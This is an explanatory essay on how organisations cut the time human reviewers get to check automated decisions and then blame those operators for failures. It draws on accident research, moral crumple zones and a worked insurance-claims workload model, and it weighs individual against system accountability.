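# Shortened review time and the blaming of operators for system failures

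## The argument that operators are set up to fail

A claims reviewer at an insurance company starts the day with a queue of 420 files. Software has already recommended payment or refusal in each one, but no recommendation takes effect until the reviewer accepts it. The shift lasts seven hours, which leaves one minute per file, though reading a file properly takes ten. If the reviewer approves a wrongful refusal, the record will show it as a human decision under the reviewer's name.

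The example is hypothetical, but its features worry a number of lawyers, engineers and social scientists. They argue that institutions use a person as a safeguard on an automated system, deny that person the means to act as one, and hold the person responsible when the safeguard fails. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law governs such arrangements, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) accuse regulators of inserting people so carelessly that both the person and the wider system are likely to fail.

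Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, from the White House's National Policy Framework to state legislation that requires it. The reasoning is that accountability stays where it was because the system assists and a person reviews its output.

### Terms

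An *operator* here means anyone who monitors an automated system or approves its outputs, including the claims reviewer, pilots and the safety drivers of self-driving cars. The *review step* is the point at which the operator must accept, change or reject an output before it takes effect. Lawyers often speak of a "human in the loop", which Crootof and colleagues define as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". They adopt that definition because regulators think in those terms, but they also call it problematic because people affect an automated system at many other points. For example, the person who sets each reviewer's caseload also affects the system.

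*Tempo* is the pace of decisions that an institution demands. Deadlines, thin staffing or a faster competitor can set it as firmly as an explicit target. *Time per case* is the working time available to reviewers divided by the number of cases they must clear. In the example, 420 minutes for 420 files gives one minute per file.

*Rubber-stamping* means approving outputs without a check that could have changed the result. *Automation bias* is the tendency, despite contrary evidence, to follow an automated recommendation or overlook problems the system didn't flag. The two are easily confused, but lack of time can fully explain rubber-stamping, while an operator with a whole morning for one file might still show automation bias, in which case extra time would help little.

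### The argument in steps

1. The institution fixes the time. The operator does not choose the caseload or the deadline.
2. The time is too short for the check that the role formally requires.
3. The operator cannot take longer without penalty, such as a missed target or a poor appraisal.
4. After a failure, employers, investigators, courts or the press treat the approval as a free and informed decision.
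5. So blame falls on someone who could not have prevented the failure, and the cause, the tempo, stays in place.

The writer Cory Doctorow has brought versions of this argument to a wide audience. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Enshittification Comes for AI* quotes his definition of a "reverse centaur" as a human conscripted into assisting a machine, whereas an ordinary centaur is a human assisted by a machine. *Doctorow's reverse centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a review of his book on the subject, gives as examples a software engineer who must review an impossible quantity of AI-generated code and a junior associate whose main job is to absorb blame. The argument above is that when one person faces both the engineer's time pressure and the associate's blame, the time pressure makes the blame unfair.

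The time a check needs depends on the operator's role, which institutions often leave vague. Crootof and colleagues list nine kinds of role. Some operators are there to correct errors, some to give reasons that a machine cannot, and some to slow a system down, since many harms come from algorithmic speed. Others merely "stand in" for regulation, as a sign that somebody has done something, or fill a "warm body" role that protects a job. One minute is plenty for an operator who only has to be present, but far too little for one who has to find an error in a file that takes ten minutes to read. The argument therefore applies where an institution presents the approval to customers, regulators or a court as a real check but allows only enough time for a symbolic one.

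The argument about responsibility relies on a principle that defenders of individual blame can accept. Crootof and colleagues write that a human in the loop might legitimately be held responsible if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The claims reviewer has the formal power and perhaps the judgment, but lacks the time. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) gives a similar list (time, expertise, evidence, authority, incentives) and uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that still look like control but no longer provide it. On that view, a logged approval may be poor evidence that the organisation could have caught or stopped anything. According to the argument, people who look back after a failure mistake the log entry for proof of a considered decision.

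The conclusion combines a claim about fairness, that the operator did not deserve the blame, with a claim about safety, that blaming the operator leaves the real cause in place. Either claim can be true without the other. An employer might punish a reviewer unfairly but then fix the cause by hiring more staff. A thoroughly negligent reviewer might deserve the sanction even though the office's pace would have caused a careful colleague to fail too. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), summarising earlier work, describes a person who takes on accountability and thereby enables a potentially faulty system. Green (2021), writing about government algorithms, objects that rules requiring human oversight let vendors and agencies shirk accountability for the harm. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both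 to public review and approval.

A short average time per case also doesn't establish that an operator had too little time for a particular case, because operators can divide their time unevenly. The claims reviewer could give ten minutes each to 20 suspicious files and still have about 33 seconds for each of the other 400. To show that short review time made a particular failure impossible to prevent, one has to show that a 33-second look would not have marked the file as suspicious and that ten minutes would have exposed the error. If the decisive document was missing from the file, more reading time would not have helped. The institution may still have set the reviewer up to fail, but it did so by withholding information.

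### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) gives the best-known account of how operators come to be blamed, though she says little about time. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, she argues that people may misattribute responsibility for an action to a human who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By her analogy, the human in a complex automated system absorbs the moral and legal force of a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. She opens with the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but she develops the concept from two older accidents.

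On 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the feedwater while trying to fix a clogged pipe, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The emergency supply could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position. The operators had to infer the water level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full, so they decided there was too much water. They shut off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

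Elish grants that the operators made things worse, but she focuses on what the blame left out. The pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Workers had tested the valves under instructions that cut corners to save the managers time and money. The newspapers reported human error. Even the presidential commission, which described systemic problems, wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

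Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which fell into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the automation dropped out of its normal mode, and the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves. One pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled, so its wings no longer gave enough lift. The controls gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing. At an extreme angle, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. French investigators cited the system's feedback and the crew's training as well as the crew's actions, while American news outlets led with the pilots. Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

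A moral crumple zone, as Elish uses the term, can form by accident through the way a system is built and certified, whereas scapegoating suggests that somebody went looking for a culprit. Her clearest example is autopilot certification, which counts the software as working correctly if the human pilot gets a specified amount of time to take over. If the software meets that standard and the aircraft still crashes, the pilot is the only part left that can have malfunctioned. A federal rule also directs responsibility toward the pilot in command by making them the "final authority" over the aircraft. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a moral crumple zone from a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame without having had any real ability to affect the outcome. A crumple zone absorbs blame *on behalf of* something else, shielding the system and the people who designed, bought or deployed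 it.

Operators are not always blamed for system failures. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician rapidly typed a wrong series of commands, the machine could deliver a dose but display an error indicating that it had not, so the technician would deliver another. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. She also notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. She expects crumple zones to form mostly right after a widely reported accident.

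The two accidents and one counterexample Elish discusses cannot show how common the pattern is. She chose famous cases, relied on existing accounts of them, and wrote about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. She credits automation with making air travel much safer and does not object to it in itself.

Elish writes about limited control in general, and lack of time is only one form of it. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked information and authority. By her account, the pilots of Flight 447 should have had the knowledge and time to recover when the stall warning first sounded, but failed to because they had little experience of flying manually and the cockpit obscured what was happening. Nobody in either case was working through a queue of approvals. The argument about shortened review time can therefore use Elish's account of misplaced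 blame, but it needs separate evidence that lack of time causes failures. It has one advantage over her cases, since anyone can count the minutes available and the files to review before an accident happens.

### What would support or refute each step

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that build and test software, proposes some of the measurements needed, pairing each condition for effective human review with indicators. For time, the indicators are the median review time relative to the decision window and the number of cases waiting. For vigilance, they are the number of deliberately planted faults the reviewer catches and the override rate compared with the machine's measured error rate. An operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, whatever the official process. A low override rate alone proves nothing, because the machine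 may be right nearly all the time. Even an override rate that matches the error rate doesn't show that the operator rejected the right cases.

The last step of the argument takes two rows in the table, since its claims about fairness and safety need different evidence.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The institution fixes the time | Quotas, deadlines or staffing levels that operators had no say in | Operators who set their own caseload |
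| The time is too short for the required check | Review times far below what a competent reviewer needs; planted errors that get through | Operators who catch planted errors at the normal working pace |
| Taking longer brings a penalty | Appraisals, pay or discipline tied to speed | Operators who routinely hold cases back and suffer nothing for it |
| Others treat the approval as free and informed | Reports, rulings and news coverage that cite the approval and ignore the workload | Inquiries that name targets and staffing among the causes |
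| The operator could not have prevented the failure | An error that a full check would have exposed and a hurried one would not | A warning visible at a glance, or inattention that had nothing to do with pace |
| The cause stays in place | The same tempo after the failure as before it | More staff, fewer cases or a redesigned system after the failure |

No single kind of evidence covers every row. Workload arithmetic can show that a full check of every case was impossible, but not what operators did with the time they had. Experiments can vary only the review time, which makes them the best test of whether time is the cause, but laboratory volunteers don't risk their careers. In other experiments, people assign blame, which helps show how outsiders interpret an approval. Records from insurers, public agencies and software companies give working review times, but usually don't show whether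 a longer review would have changed the decision. Military targeting, including the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raises the same questions where the stakes are highest and the records are hardest to get. Accident investigations reconstruct a single failure in great detail, but by their nature they leave out the days when a hurried operator caught the error.

Law and safety theory address how much responsibility an operator with too little time still bears, a question that measurement cannot settle. One answer is a just culture, a rule for handling errors that excuses ordinary mistakes and punishes reckless conduct. Under such a rule, someone has to decide whether an operator who approves a file after one minute, when the job allows only one minute, made an ordinary mistake, acted recklessly, or was not at fault.

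## Why organisations shorten review time, and what the arithmetic implies

Several researchers who study accidents would expect even an ordinary manager to give the claims reviewer only one minute per file. Jens Rasmussen, Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants, ships, aircraft and control rooms rather than office work. Their accounts lead to different predictions when applied to review work, and records could contradict each prediction.

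### Drift towards the safety boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. People vary how they do a job from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random jostling of gas molecules. But management pushes the work away from economic failure, and workers push it away from overload by looking for easier ways to do it. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary.

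This can happen without anyone noticing, because hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, and when one weakens, the others hide the effect. Suppose the claims reviewers drift from ten minutes per file to six. An auditor or an appeal catches most of what they now miss, so nothing visible goes wrong and six minutes becomes normal. Meanwhile, the auditor may have started sampling fewer files, assuming the reviewers are reading them. Rasmussen's own example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. He traces the accident to decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, harbours and schedules by people in different parts of the company, each trying to save money and none able to see the whole operation.

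Rasmussen also explains why operators get the blame. Workers with a real workload almost never follow every instruction, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule. After an accident, it is therefore easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by doing what everyone did. Accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70–80% of cases.

If Rasmussen is right, time per case should shrink gradually under steady cost pressure, without anyone deciding that it should. Records showing that it held level for years under that pressure, or fell in a single step on a manager's written order, would count against his theory. But he also allows that safety campaigns can counter the pressure while they last, which could be used to explain away level review times. A fair test would therefore have to identify the pressures before looking at the review times. His evidence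 is also one-sided, because he relies on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, which leave out organisations that drifted for a while and then corrected themselves.

He doubts that a bigger safety margin will last, because people adapt to it and use it up. He would rather show workers where the boundary is and let them practise near it. A review office might do this by measuring the speed at which reviewers start to miss planted errors, and telling them what it is.

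### Trading thoroughness for efficiency

Hollnagel's presentation on air traffic safety, *The ETTO Principle* (2013), focuses on the people doing the work. ETTO stands for efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. Hollnagel argues that people and organisations practically always trade time spent preparing an action against time spent carrying it out. When output has priority, they prepare less and rely on rules of thumb such as "Normally OK, no need to check" and "Will be checked by someone else".

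An air traffic controller handling arrivals at Frankfurt needs about 4.7 seconds to give one clearance in the standard wording and about 3.0 seconds in a shortened version. At 50 arrivals an hour and 14 transmissions per arrival, saving even one second per transmission frees more than 11 minutes an hour.

Usually nothing bad happens when people take shortcuts. Hollnagel retells a case from a 1931 safety manual in which a saw operator pushed boards past the blade with his fingers instead of the stick provided. He did this about 20 times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times, before he lost his thumb. According to Hollnagel, the same shortcuts produce the successes and the failures, and making the trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness is never wrong in itself. People demand thoroughness afterwards, once they know that efficiency was the wrong choice on that occasion. *Principle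 7. Trade-offs*, from a set of air traffic safety principles, similarly warns that after a bad outcome it is too easy to look at only one side of the trade-off.

Reviewers may also choose to work faster than they have to, which complicates the argument that the institution fixes the time. In his book on the principle, Hollnagel points out that people rarely know how long a task will take or when something will interrupt it, so it makes sense to work faster and keep some time in reserve. A reviewer allowed two minutes per file might therefore use one and save the other for longer files or interruptions. If logs showed reviewers finishing at three in the afternoon and waiting for the shift to end, a quota could not fully explain their haste. It might still contribute, since a reviewer who fears missing the quota has a reason to build up a reserve.

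The general ETTO principle is nearly impossible to refute, because any behaviour falls somewhere between efficient and thorough. The claim that success and failure come from the same shortcuts is easier to test. An investigator could compare the approvals that preceded a failure with a sample of uneventful ones from the same week. If quick approvals occurred only before failures, Hollnagel would be wrong about that office, and the employer would have a stronger case for blaming the individual.

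### How spare capacity becomes higher output

If Woods (2002) is right, new software that does part of the reviewer's work will relieve the pressure only briefly. His "law of stretched systems", in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, is that every system operates at its capacity and that people will exploit any improvement to reach "a new intensity and tempo of activity". He quotes a review of military technology, in a volume on the Gulf War, in which Cordesman and Wagner found that when equipment was designed to ease the operators' burden, commanders used it to demand more from them.

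Woods blames part of this on what he calls the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing anything else. In practice, the work left to people changes too. Practitioners find ways to cope with the new demands, and because they cope well, designers don't see how hard the work has become. When practitioners can no longer cope, people looking back attribute the failure to human error.

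If Woods's law holds, software that halves the work in each file should lead a review office to roughly double the caseload, leaving the reviewer no less hurried than before. An office that installed the software without raising the caseload would be a counterexample, and enough such offices would show that the law is only a tendency of some employers. Woods draws on observational studies of work in several fields but does not count the workplaces where workloads stayed lower, so "law" is a strong word. He does write that designers are free to ignore his laws, but not to escape the consequences.

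Knowing when review time shortened would help distinguish Woods's account from Rasmussen's. Woods would expect the caseload to rise soon after a new tool arrives, while Rasmussen's drift can occur without new technology, as long as pressure continues.

### Why monitoring is hard even with time

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains why restoring review time might not be enough. She wrote mainly about process plants, where a computer ran the equipment and a person watched it. *The ironies of human factors* (2024) adopts her definition of an irony as a solution that expands the problem it was supposed to solve. One of her ironies is that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly.

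Speed is one obstacle to reviewing a computer's decisions. A computer can make a fully specified decision faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the person can't check in real time that it followed its rules and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, it's unclear why that judgement should override the computer's. Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

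Citing earlier laboratory work, she also writes that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. People also stop watching a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. The traditional remedy is to make operators keep a written log, but they can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are. It seems at least as easy to click "approve" without thinking.

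Skills fade as well, since an operator who only monitors gets no practice at the job. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to step in lacks that feel and must decide on minimal information. Automation can also make the rest of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. If software settles the simple claims, those left for reviewers will take longer on average than claims used to, and a time allowance based on the old average will be too short.

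She also reports a study in which performance got worse with computer help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. If verifying an output takes as long as producing it by hand, fully checking every case uses up all the money automation would save. The institution then has to accept a smaller saving or check less thoroughly.

Bainbridge's remedies sacrifice some efficiency. If a person must monitor the details of the computer's decisions, she recommends that the computer use methods and a speed the person can follow, even if a faster method exists. She also suggests that operators spend time at the manual controls during each shift, that alarms signal rare events, and that the system shut down automatically where stopping is simple and cheap. She wants a reliable automatic response to failures that happen too fast for a person to respond.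 If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant.

Her claim would be weaker if operators caught planted errors as reliably at the end of a long shift on a dependable system as at the beginning. Some inspection studies find no decline. Her half-hour limit also may not apply to claims work, because a reviewer reads one file after another rather than staring at a dial that never moves. Her point about the computer's speed carries over to claims work more easily because it doesn't depend on boredom.

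### Calculating time per case

None of these four theories gives a number. For a given office, time per case follows from three quantities that the employer usually knows:

t = (R × S) / N

Here t is in seconds, R is the number of reviewers, N is the number of cases that day, and S is the usable seconds in each reviewer's day, excluding breaks, meetings, training and computer trouble. An employer who bases S on an eight-hour paid day when only 6.5 hours are usable overstates the time per case by 23%.

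The following example and its numbers are invented. An insurer has six reviewers with 6.5 usable hours each per day, which gives 140,400 seconds of review time a day. With 1,200 cases a day, each case gets 117 seconds. The insurer then buys software that prepares recommendations faster and, much as Woods would predict, takes on 6,000 cases a day without hiring anyone. Each case now gets 23.4 seconds.

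Suppose a full check, in which the reviewer reads the documents and compares them with the policy, takes 480 seconds. To check all 6,000 cases, the insurer would need 6,000 × 480 / 23,400 = 123.1 reviewers, so it would have to employ 124. If it has six, each is assigned 1,000 cases. A reviewer who insisted on full checks would finish about 49 and leave about 951 untouched.

An employer can dispute the 480 seconds, and should if experienced reviewers need less. But even if a full check took only two minutes, 6,000 cases would require 31 reviewers. The reviewers cannot close the gap by working harder. Unless a manager or a legal limit on workload changes R or N, they can only choose which cases to neglect, or neglect all of them a little.

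### From seconds to errors caught

The formula gives the time available but not what reviewers find in it. For that the example needs a detection curve, meaning the probability that a reviewer notices a wrong output after t seconds on the case:

p(t) = 0.9(1 − e^(−(t−10)/120)) for t above 10 seconds, and zero before that

The 10 is the time the reviewer takes to open the file and find their place, before they can detect anything. The 120 sets how quickly detection improves after that. The 0.9 is the highest possible detection rate, because one error in ten leaves no trace in the file.

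The exponential part assumes that the reviewer has the same chance, 1/120 or about 0.8%, of finding a findable error in each further second of searching. The chance of not having found it after s seconds is then e^(−s/120), and the chance of having found it is 1 − e^(−s/120). Andrews also uses a chance of detection per second (2% in his example), accumulated over the search, to model how people spot an approaching aircraft. In his model the chance can change as the aircraft comes closer, whereas the curve here keeps it constant.

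Psychologists have measured curves of this shape by controlling how long people may think and plotting accuracy against time. *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions* describes ways to control the time, such as deadlines, payoffs or a signal to respond. The widely used equation, given in *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*, has the same three parts: a delay, a rate and a ceiling. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* explains that accuracy reaches about 63% of its ceiling at the delay plus one time constant. In the insurer's case that is after 130 seconds, when a reviewer would catch 57% of all errors.

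The resemblance has limits. Those two papers plot d′, which measures how well someone tells targets from non-targets and so takes account of false alarms, whereas the insurer's curve covers only errors caught. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* fits the same shape to the probability of a correct answer, but its participants had only 0.7 to 4.2 seconds to respond, which is too short to read an insurance file. Research on industrial inspection comes closer, since *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* describes the usual measure there as the cumulative probability of finding a target within a given time. Experiments therefore give some support to the curve's shape, but none to the values 0.9, 10 and 120.

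If 2% of the software's outputs are wrong, the curve gives these results for one day:

| Cases | Reviewers | Seconds per case | Wrong outputs | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 6 | 117 | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| 6,000 | 6 | 23.4 | 120 | 11 | 109 |
| 6,000 | 124 | 480 | 120 | 106 | 14 |

The six reviewers work the same hours in both rows. In the second row they see five times as many wrong outputs but catch slightly fewer, so the number they miss rises almost tenfold. Each reviewer goes from approving about two wrong outputs a day to approving about 18. If their employer counted errors by approver, all six would seem to have suddenly become much worse at their work.

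The same curve shows why an insurer might choose a short review without being careless. Suppose a reviewer costs one cent a second ($36 an hour) and each missed error does $1,000 of damage. Extra reading then pays for itself up to about 335 seconds per case. But if the insurer bears only $100 of the damage and the customer bears the rest, extra reading stops paying for itself after about 59 seconds, and even a review of that length barely covers its own cost. In this example, a manager who calculated everything correctly would still shorten the review, because the customer bears most of the damage.

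### A glance at every case or full checks on a few

With six reviewers and 6,000 cases, the insurer could review only some of the cases. The available 140,400 seconds are enough for full checks on 292 cases, or 4.9% of the total. Whether that works better than spending 23.4 seconds on every case depends on how many of the errors are in those 292 cases.

A full check catches 88.2% of the errors in the files it covers, while a 23.4-second look at every file catches 9.5% of all errors. The two methods catch the same number when the files selected for full checks contain about 10.8% (9.5 / 88.2) of all errors, or 13 of the 120. If the insurer picks the 292 files at random, they will contain about six errors and the reviewers will catch five, less than half of what they would catch by glancing at every file. For full checks to match the quick look, about 4.4% of the selected files must be wrong,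 compared with 2% of files overall.

That standard is not demanding if the insurer has any useful sign of trouble, such as an unusual amount or a conflict between two documents. The software's confidence score is riskier to rely on. If the software makes its worst mistakes with high confidence, the files containing them will never reach a reviewer.

At 23.4 seconds per case, the reviewers spend 10 seconds opening each file, which takes almost 17 of their combined 39 hours. As an intermediate option, they could give 56 seconds each to about 2,500 files chosen at random and ignore the others, which would catch about 14 errors instead of 11. Under this curve, spending 56 seconds on each randomly chosen file catches the most errors per hour of review.

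These comparisons depend heavily on the invented numbers. If the 120 were replaced with 30, so that reviewers found errors much faster, the quick look at every file would catch 39 of the 120 errors. Full checks would then have to cover 36% of the errors to match it. If opening a file took 25 seconds instead of 10, the quick look would catch nothing. An insurer could find out which case applies by planting errors and varying the review time.

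Under selective review, about 5,708 cases a day would go through with no human check, and the insurer would have to record that. When reviewers glance at every case, the log contains 6,000 human approvals, although more than nine in ten wrong outputs still get through. An insurer that has promised regulators or customers a human decision in every case may therefore prefer to have reviewers glance at everything, even when selective review would catch more errors.

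### Limits of the model

The curve is the same for the last case of the day as for the first. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task* (2007), Ghylin, Drury and colleagues analysed data from 66 working airport screeners who searched simulated X-ray images for weapons and explosives. Each screener worked for four hours or 1,000 images, whichever came first; each reviewer in the example also has 1,000 files. The screeners detected fewer threats in the third and fourth hours than in the first, but they also raised fewer false alarms, so their ability to tell a threat from a harmless object had not measurably declined. They had become less willing to report anything and ended their searches sooner. A tired reviewer might likewise stop reading after 60 seconds when 117 are available.

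The screeners had no breaks, and Ghylin and colleagues think breaks might have reduced or removed the decline. They cite a four-hour inspection task in which the inspectors chose their own breaks and detection did not change significantly. Results from other studies they cite differ on how soon performance falls, and in some it does not fall at all, so there is no standard correction for fatigue to add to the formula.

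Earlier research summarised by Ghylin and colleagues suggests that inspectors lean towards reporting nothing as targets become rarer and harder to make out. The model instead assumes that a reviewer is equally good at catching an error whether 2% or 0.02% of outputs are wrong. Better software could therefore make its reviewers worse at catching errors, which fits Bainbridge's remark about systems that have worked well for a long time. The experiments on automated advice are needed to determine how much of this comes from time pressure and how much from trust in the machine.

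The model also leaves out correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly rejects. Someone who rejected all 6,000 recommendations would catch every error, but the review would be useless. The model also counts all errors equally, though a refused cancer treatment matters more than a misspelled address. Reviewers who spend their few seconds on the cases with the most at stake could do far more good than the number of errors caught indicates.

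Doubling the full check to 960 seconds would catch about two more of the 120 errors. The ceiling of 0.9 means that 12 errors, such as a missing document, would remain however long the reviewer looked. Bainbridge describes a similar problem in industry, where automatic control compensates for a fault so well that the readings look normal until it is too late to recover. To catch such an error, a claims reviewer needs a reason to suspect that something is missing and the authority to hold the payment decision while someone looks for it.

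## Individual and system accountability compared

At 23 seconds a case, each of the insurer's six reviewers approves about 18 wrong outputs a day. Suppose a newspaper reports one of them, a refusal that left a patient without treatment. The insurer could start by asking who approved it, or why that person had 1,000 files to review that day. In *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) calls the first the person approach and the second the system approach.

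### Errors as causes and errors as consequences

Managers who take the person approach put unsafe acts down to forgetfulness, carelessness, poor motivation or recklessness. They respond with warnings, retraining, extra procedures and discipline. Those who take the system approach expect mistakes even in the best organisations and look for the conditions that provoke them.

Reason compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move. An accident usually happens only when holes in several slices briefly line up. Some holes come from "active failures", the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Others come from "latent conditions", which designers, procedure writers and senior managers create, sometimes years earlier, and which can lead to time pressure or understaffing. Nobody can predict the specific slips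 a reviewer will make, but the insurer could have calculated its review time per case before the first wrongful refusal.

He also argues that the same circumstances provoke similar errors regardless of who is involved. The insurer could test this by planting errors for its reviewers to find. If all six miss about the same share at 23 seconds per review, replacing one of them won't help. If one misses far more than the others, that reviewer needs attention whatever the caseload.

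Coupling trains by hand killed about 16,000 railroad workers and disabled 170,000 in seven years of the late nineteenth century. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* recounts that managers took the person approach, blaming worker error, and that hand coupling ended only when the government outlawed it.

Dekker, in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, treats human error as the starting point of an investigation. He follows Paul Fitts, a founder of aviation psychology. According to *The New View of Human Error*, a chapter of Dekker's field guide, Fitts reviewed 460 cases of "pilot error" in 1947 and found that many pilots had confused the handles for the flaps and the landing gear. The handles looked and felt alike and were close together, and blaming the pilots would have left that design unchanged. Dekker assumes that people do what seems reasonable given their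 tools, goals, knowledge and resources, so an investigator should find out why an action made sense at the time.

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that even a search for the hidden fault can be too narrow. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* calls for explanations of accidents to include social and organisational structures. The trade magazine Control quotes her as saying that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because of the way the parts interact. She therefore treats safety as a problem of control. In the insurer's office, the software could meet its accuracy target, the reviewers their quota and the auditor the agreed sample size, while 109 wrong outputs still go out every day. The office lacks someone who compares that number with a limit and has the power to slow the work down.

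Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* shows how investigators can describe a system problem as a personal failing. After an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the official report listed four causes, all of them failures by the crew. One was that the pilots had not gone back to basic radio navigation when the automation became confusing and "demanded an excessive workload". The report mentioned the design of the navigation software only as a contributory factor.

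Managers can create schedule pressure while sincerely saying that safety comes first. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a screensaver that Space Shuttle employees received before the Columbia disaster. It counted down to a launch that would effectively complete the International Space Station.

### The case for holding individuals to account

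Reason writes that blaming individuals is appealing partly because it is emotionally satisfying, suits managers and is legally simpler. But there are also better arguments for individual accountability, and supporters of the system approach accept some of them.

One argument for holding individuals accountable is that authority carries duties. Dekker's *Just culture* (2008) describes a "discretionary space" in which people such as surgeons and pilots make difficult decisions that no improvement to the system can make for them. He thinks they would not want to lose that responsibility, because it is part of what makes their work meaningful. A reviewer with the authority to refuse a stranger's medical claim likewise owes that stranger some care.

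Another argument for individual accountability is deterrence. In 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed near Miami, killing 110 people, after oxygen generators in its hold caught fire. Employees of a maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had loaded them without safety caps. The editor of *Aviation Week and Space Technology* supported the prosecution that followed, arguing that people need some fear of the consequences of doing their jobs badly.

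Dekker replies that the contractor had no caps in Miami, so nobody could have fitted them. The instructions also required hurried mechanics to distinguish generators that had "expired" from those that had been "expended". In *Just culture*, he argues that threats of prosecution stop people from reporting errors but don't prevent the errors themselves. He cites a 50% fall in incident reports after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss.

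This argument works well against punishing slips, which nobody chooses to make. It works less well for a reviewer deciding whether to invent a note in the file, since fear of dismissal could plausibly affect that choice. Dekker also calls it a "complete illusion" that an organisation can punish and learn at the same time. A fall in reports after one prosecution shows that punishment can make learning harder, but not that the two are incompatible. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) cites an experiment in which people who had to justify their decisions showed less automation bias, though having to justify a decision is much milder than facing prosecution.

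Victims and their families also have a claim to an explanation. Someone who lost a relative because of a wrongful refusal may want to know who made the decision and why, and being told that the process has been revised does not answer that. Dekker acknowledges that protecting people who report incidents can keep information from patients and families who have a right to it.

The hardest argument philosophically is what Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. In the insurer's case, the vendor built the software, one manager bought it, another set the caseload, the finance department froze hiring, and a reviewer clicked "accept", so each can blame the others.

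In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) rejects the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. Thompson observes that political leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that the gesture often ends the search for anyone else responsible. If only the organisation is to blame, all its members are equally guilty or equally excused, whatever each of them did.

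His example is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Victims' families were among its critics. The commission wrote that information "was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, so readers who wanted to prevent a repeat couldn't tell which job to redesign. Investigators may therefore need to name individuals even when they have no interest in punishing anyone.

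### How a time limit affects the conditions for blame

According to Thompson, people are generally responsible for an outcome insofar as they caused it and did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Judging an operator's responsibility therefore means asking what the operator knew, what they controlled and whether they had a feasible alternative.

A reviewer with 23 seconds per file usually does not know when a file contains an error, but does know that they haven't checked it properly. They may also know that about one output in 50 is wrong, which is 20 in a day's 1,000 files. Thompson does not excuse executives merely because they could not foresee a particular subordinate's mistake, since any competent official should expect common kinds of failure. By the same standard, the reviewer cannot claim complete ignorance. But the executive who set the caseload can expect the same errors and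 has more power to prevent them.

Control is harder to judge because the reviewer has more control over a single file than over the whole day's queue. The reviewer could have spent eight minutes on the file that went wrong and would probably have found the error. The same is true of any other file, but the reviewer has time to do this for only about 49 of the 1,000 in the queue. Investigators looking back at the file that caused harm will easily conclude that the reviewer could have caught the error. To blame the reviewer for missing it, they should also have to show that something visible in the 23-second review was a reason to choose that file over the others.

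Dekker describes how an institution can give people too little authority to decide what to do but still hold them accountable for the consequences. It limits their discretionary space before the event, then judges them afterwards as if that space had been wide. For example, a reviewer who had no say over the caseload may be disciplined as though they had been free to take as long as necessary.

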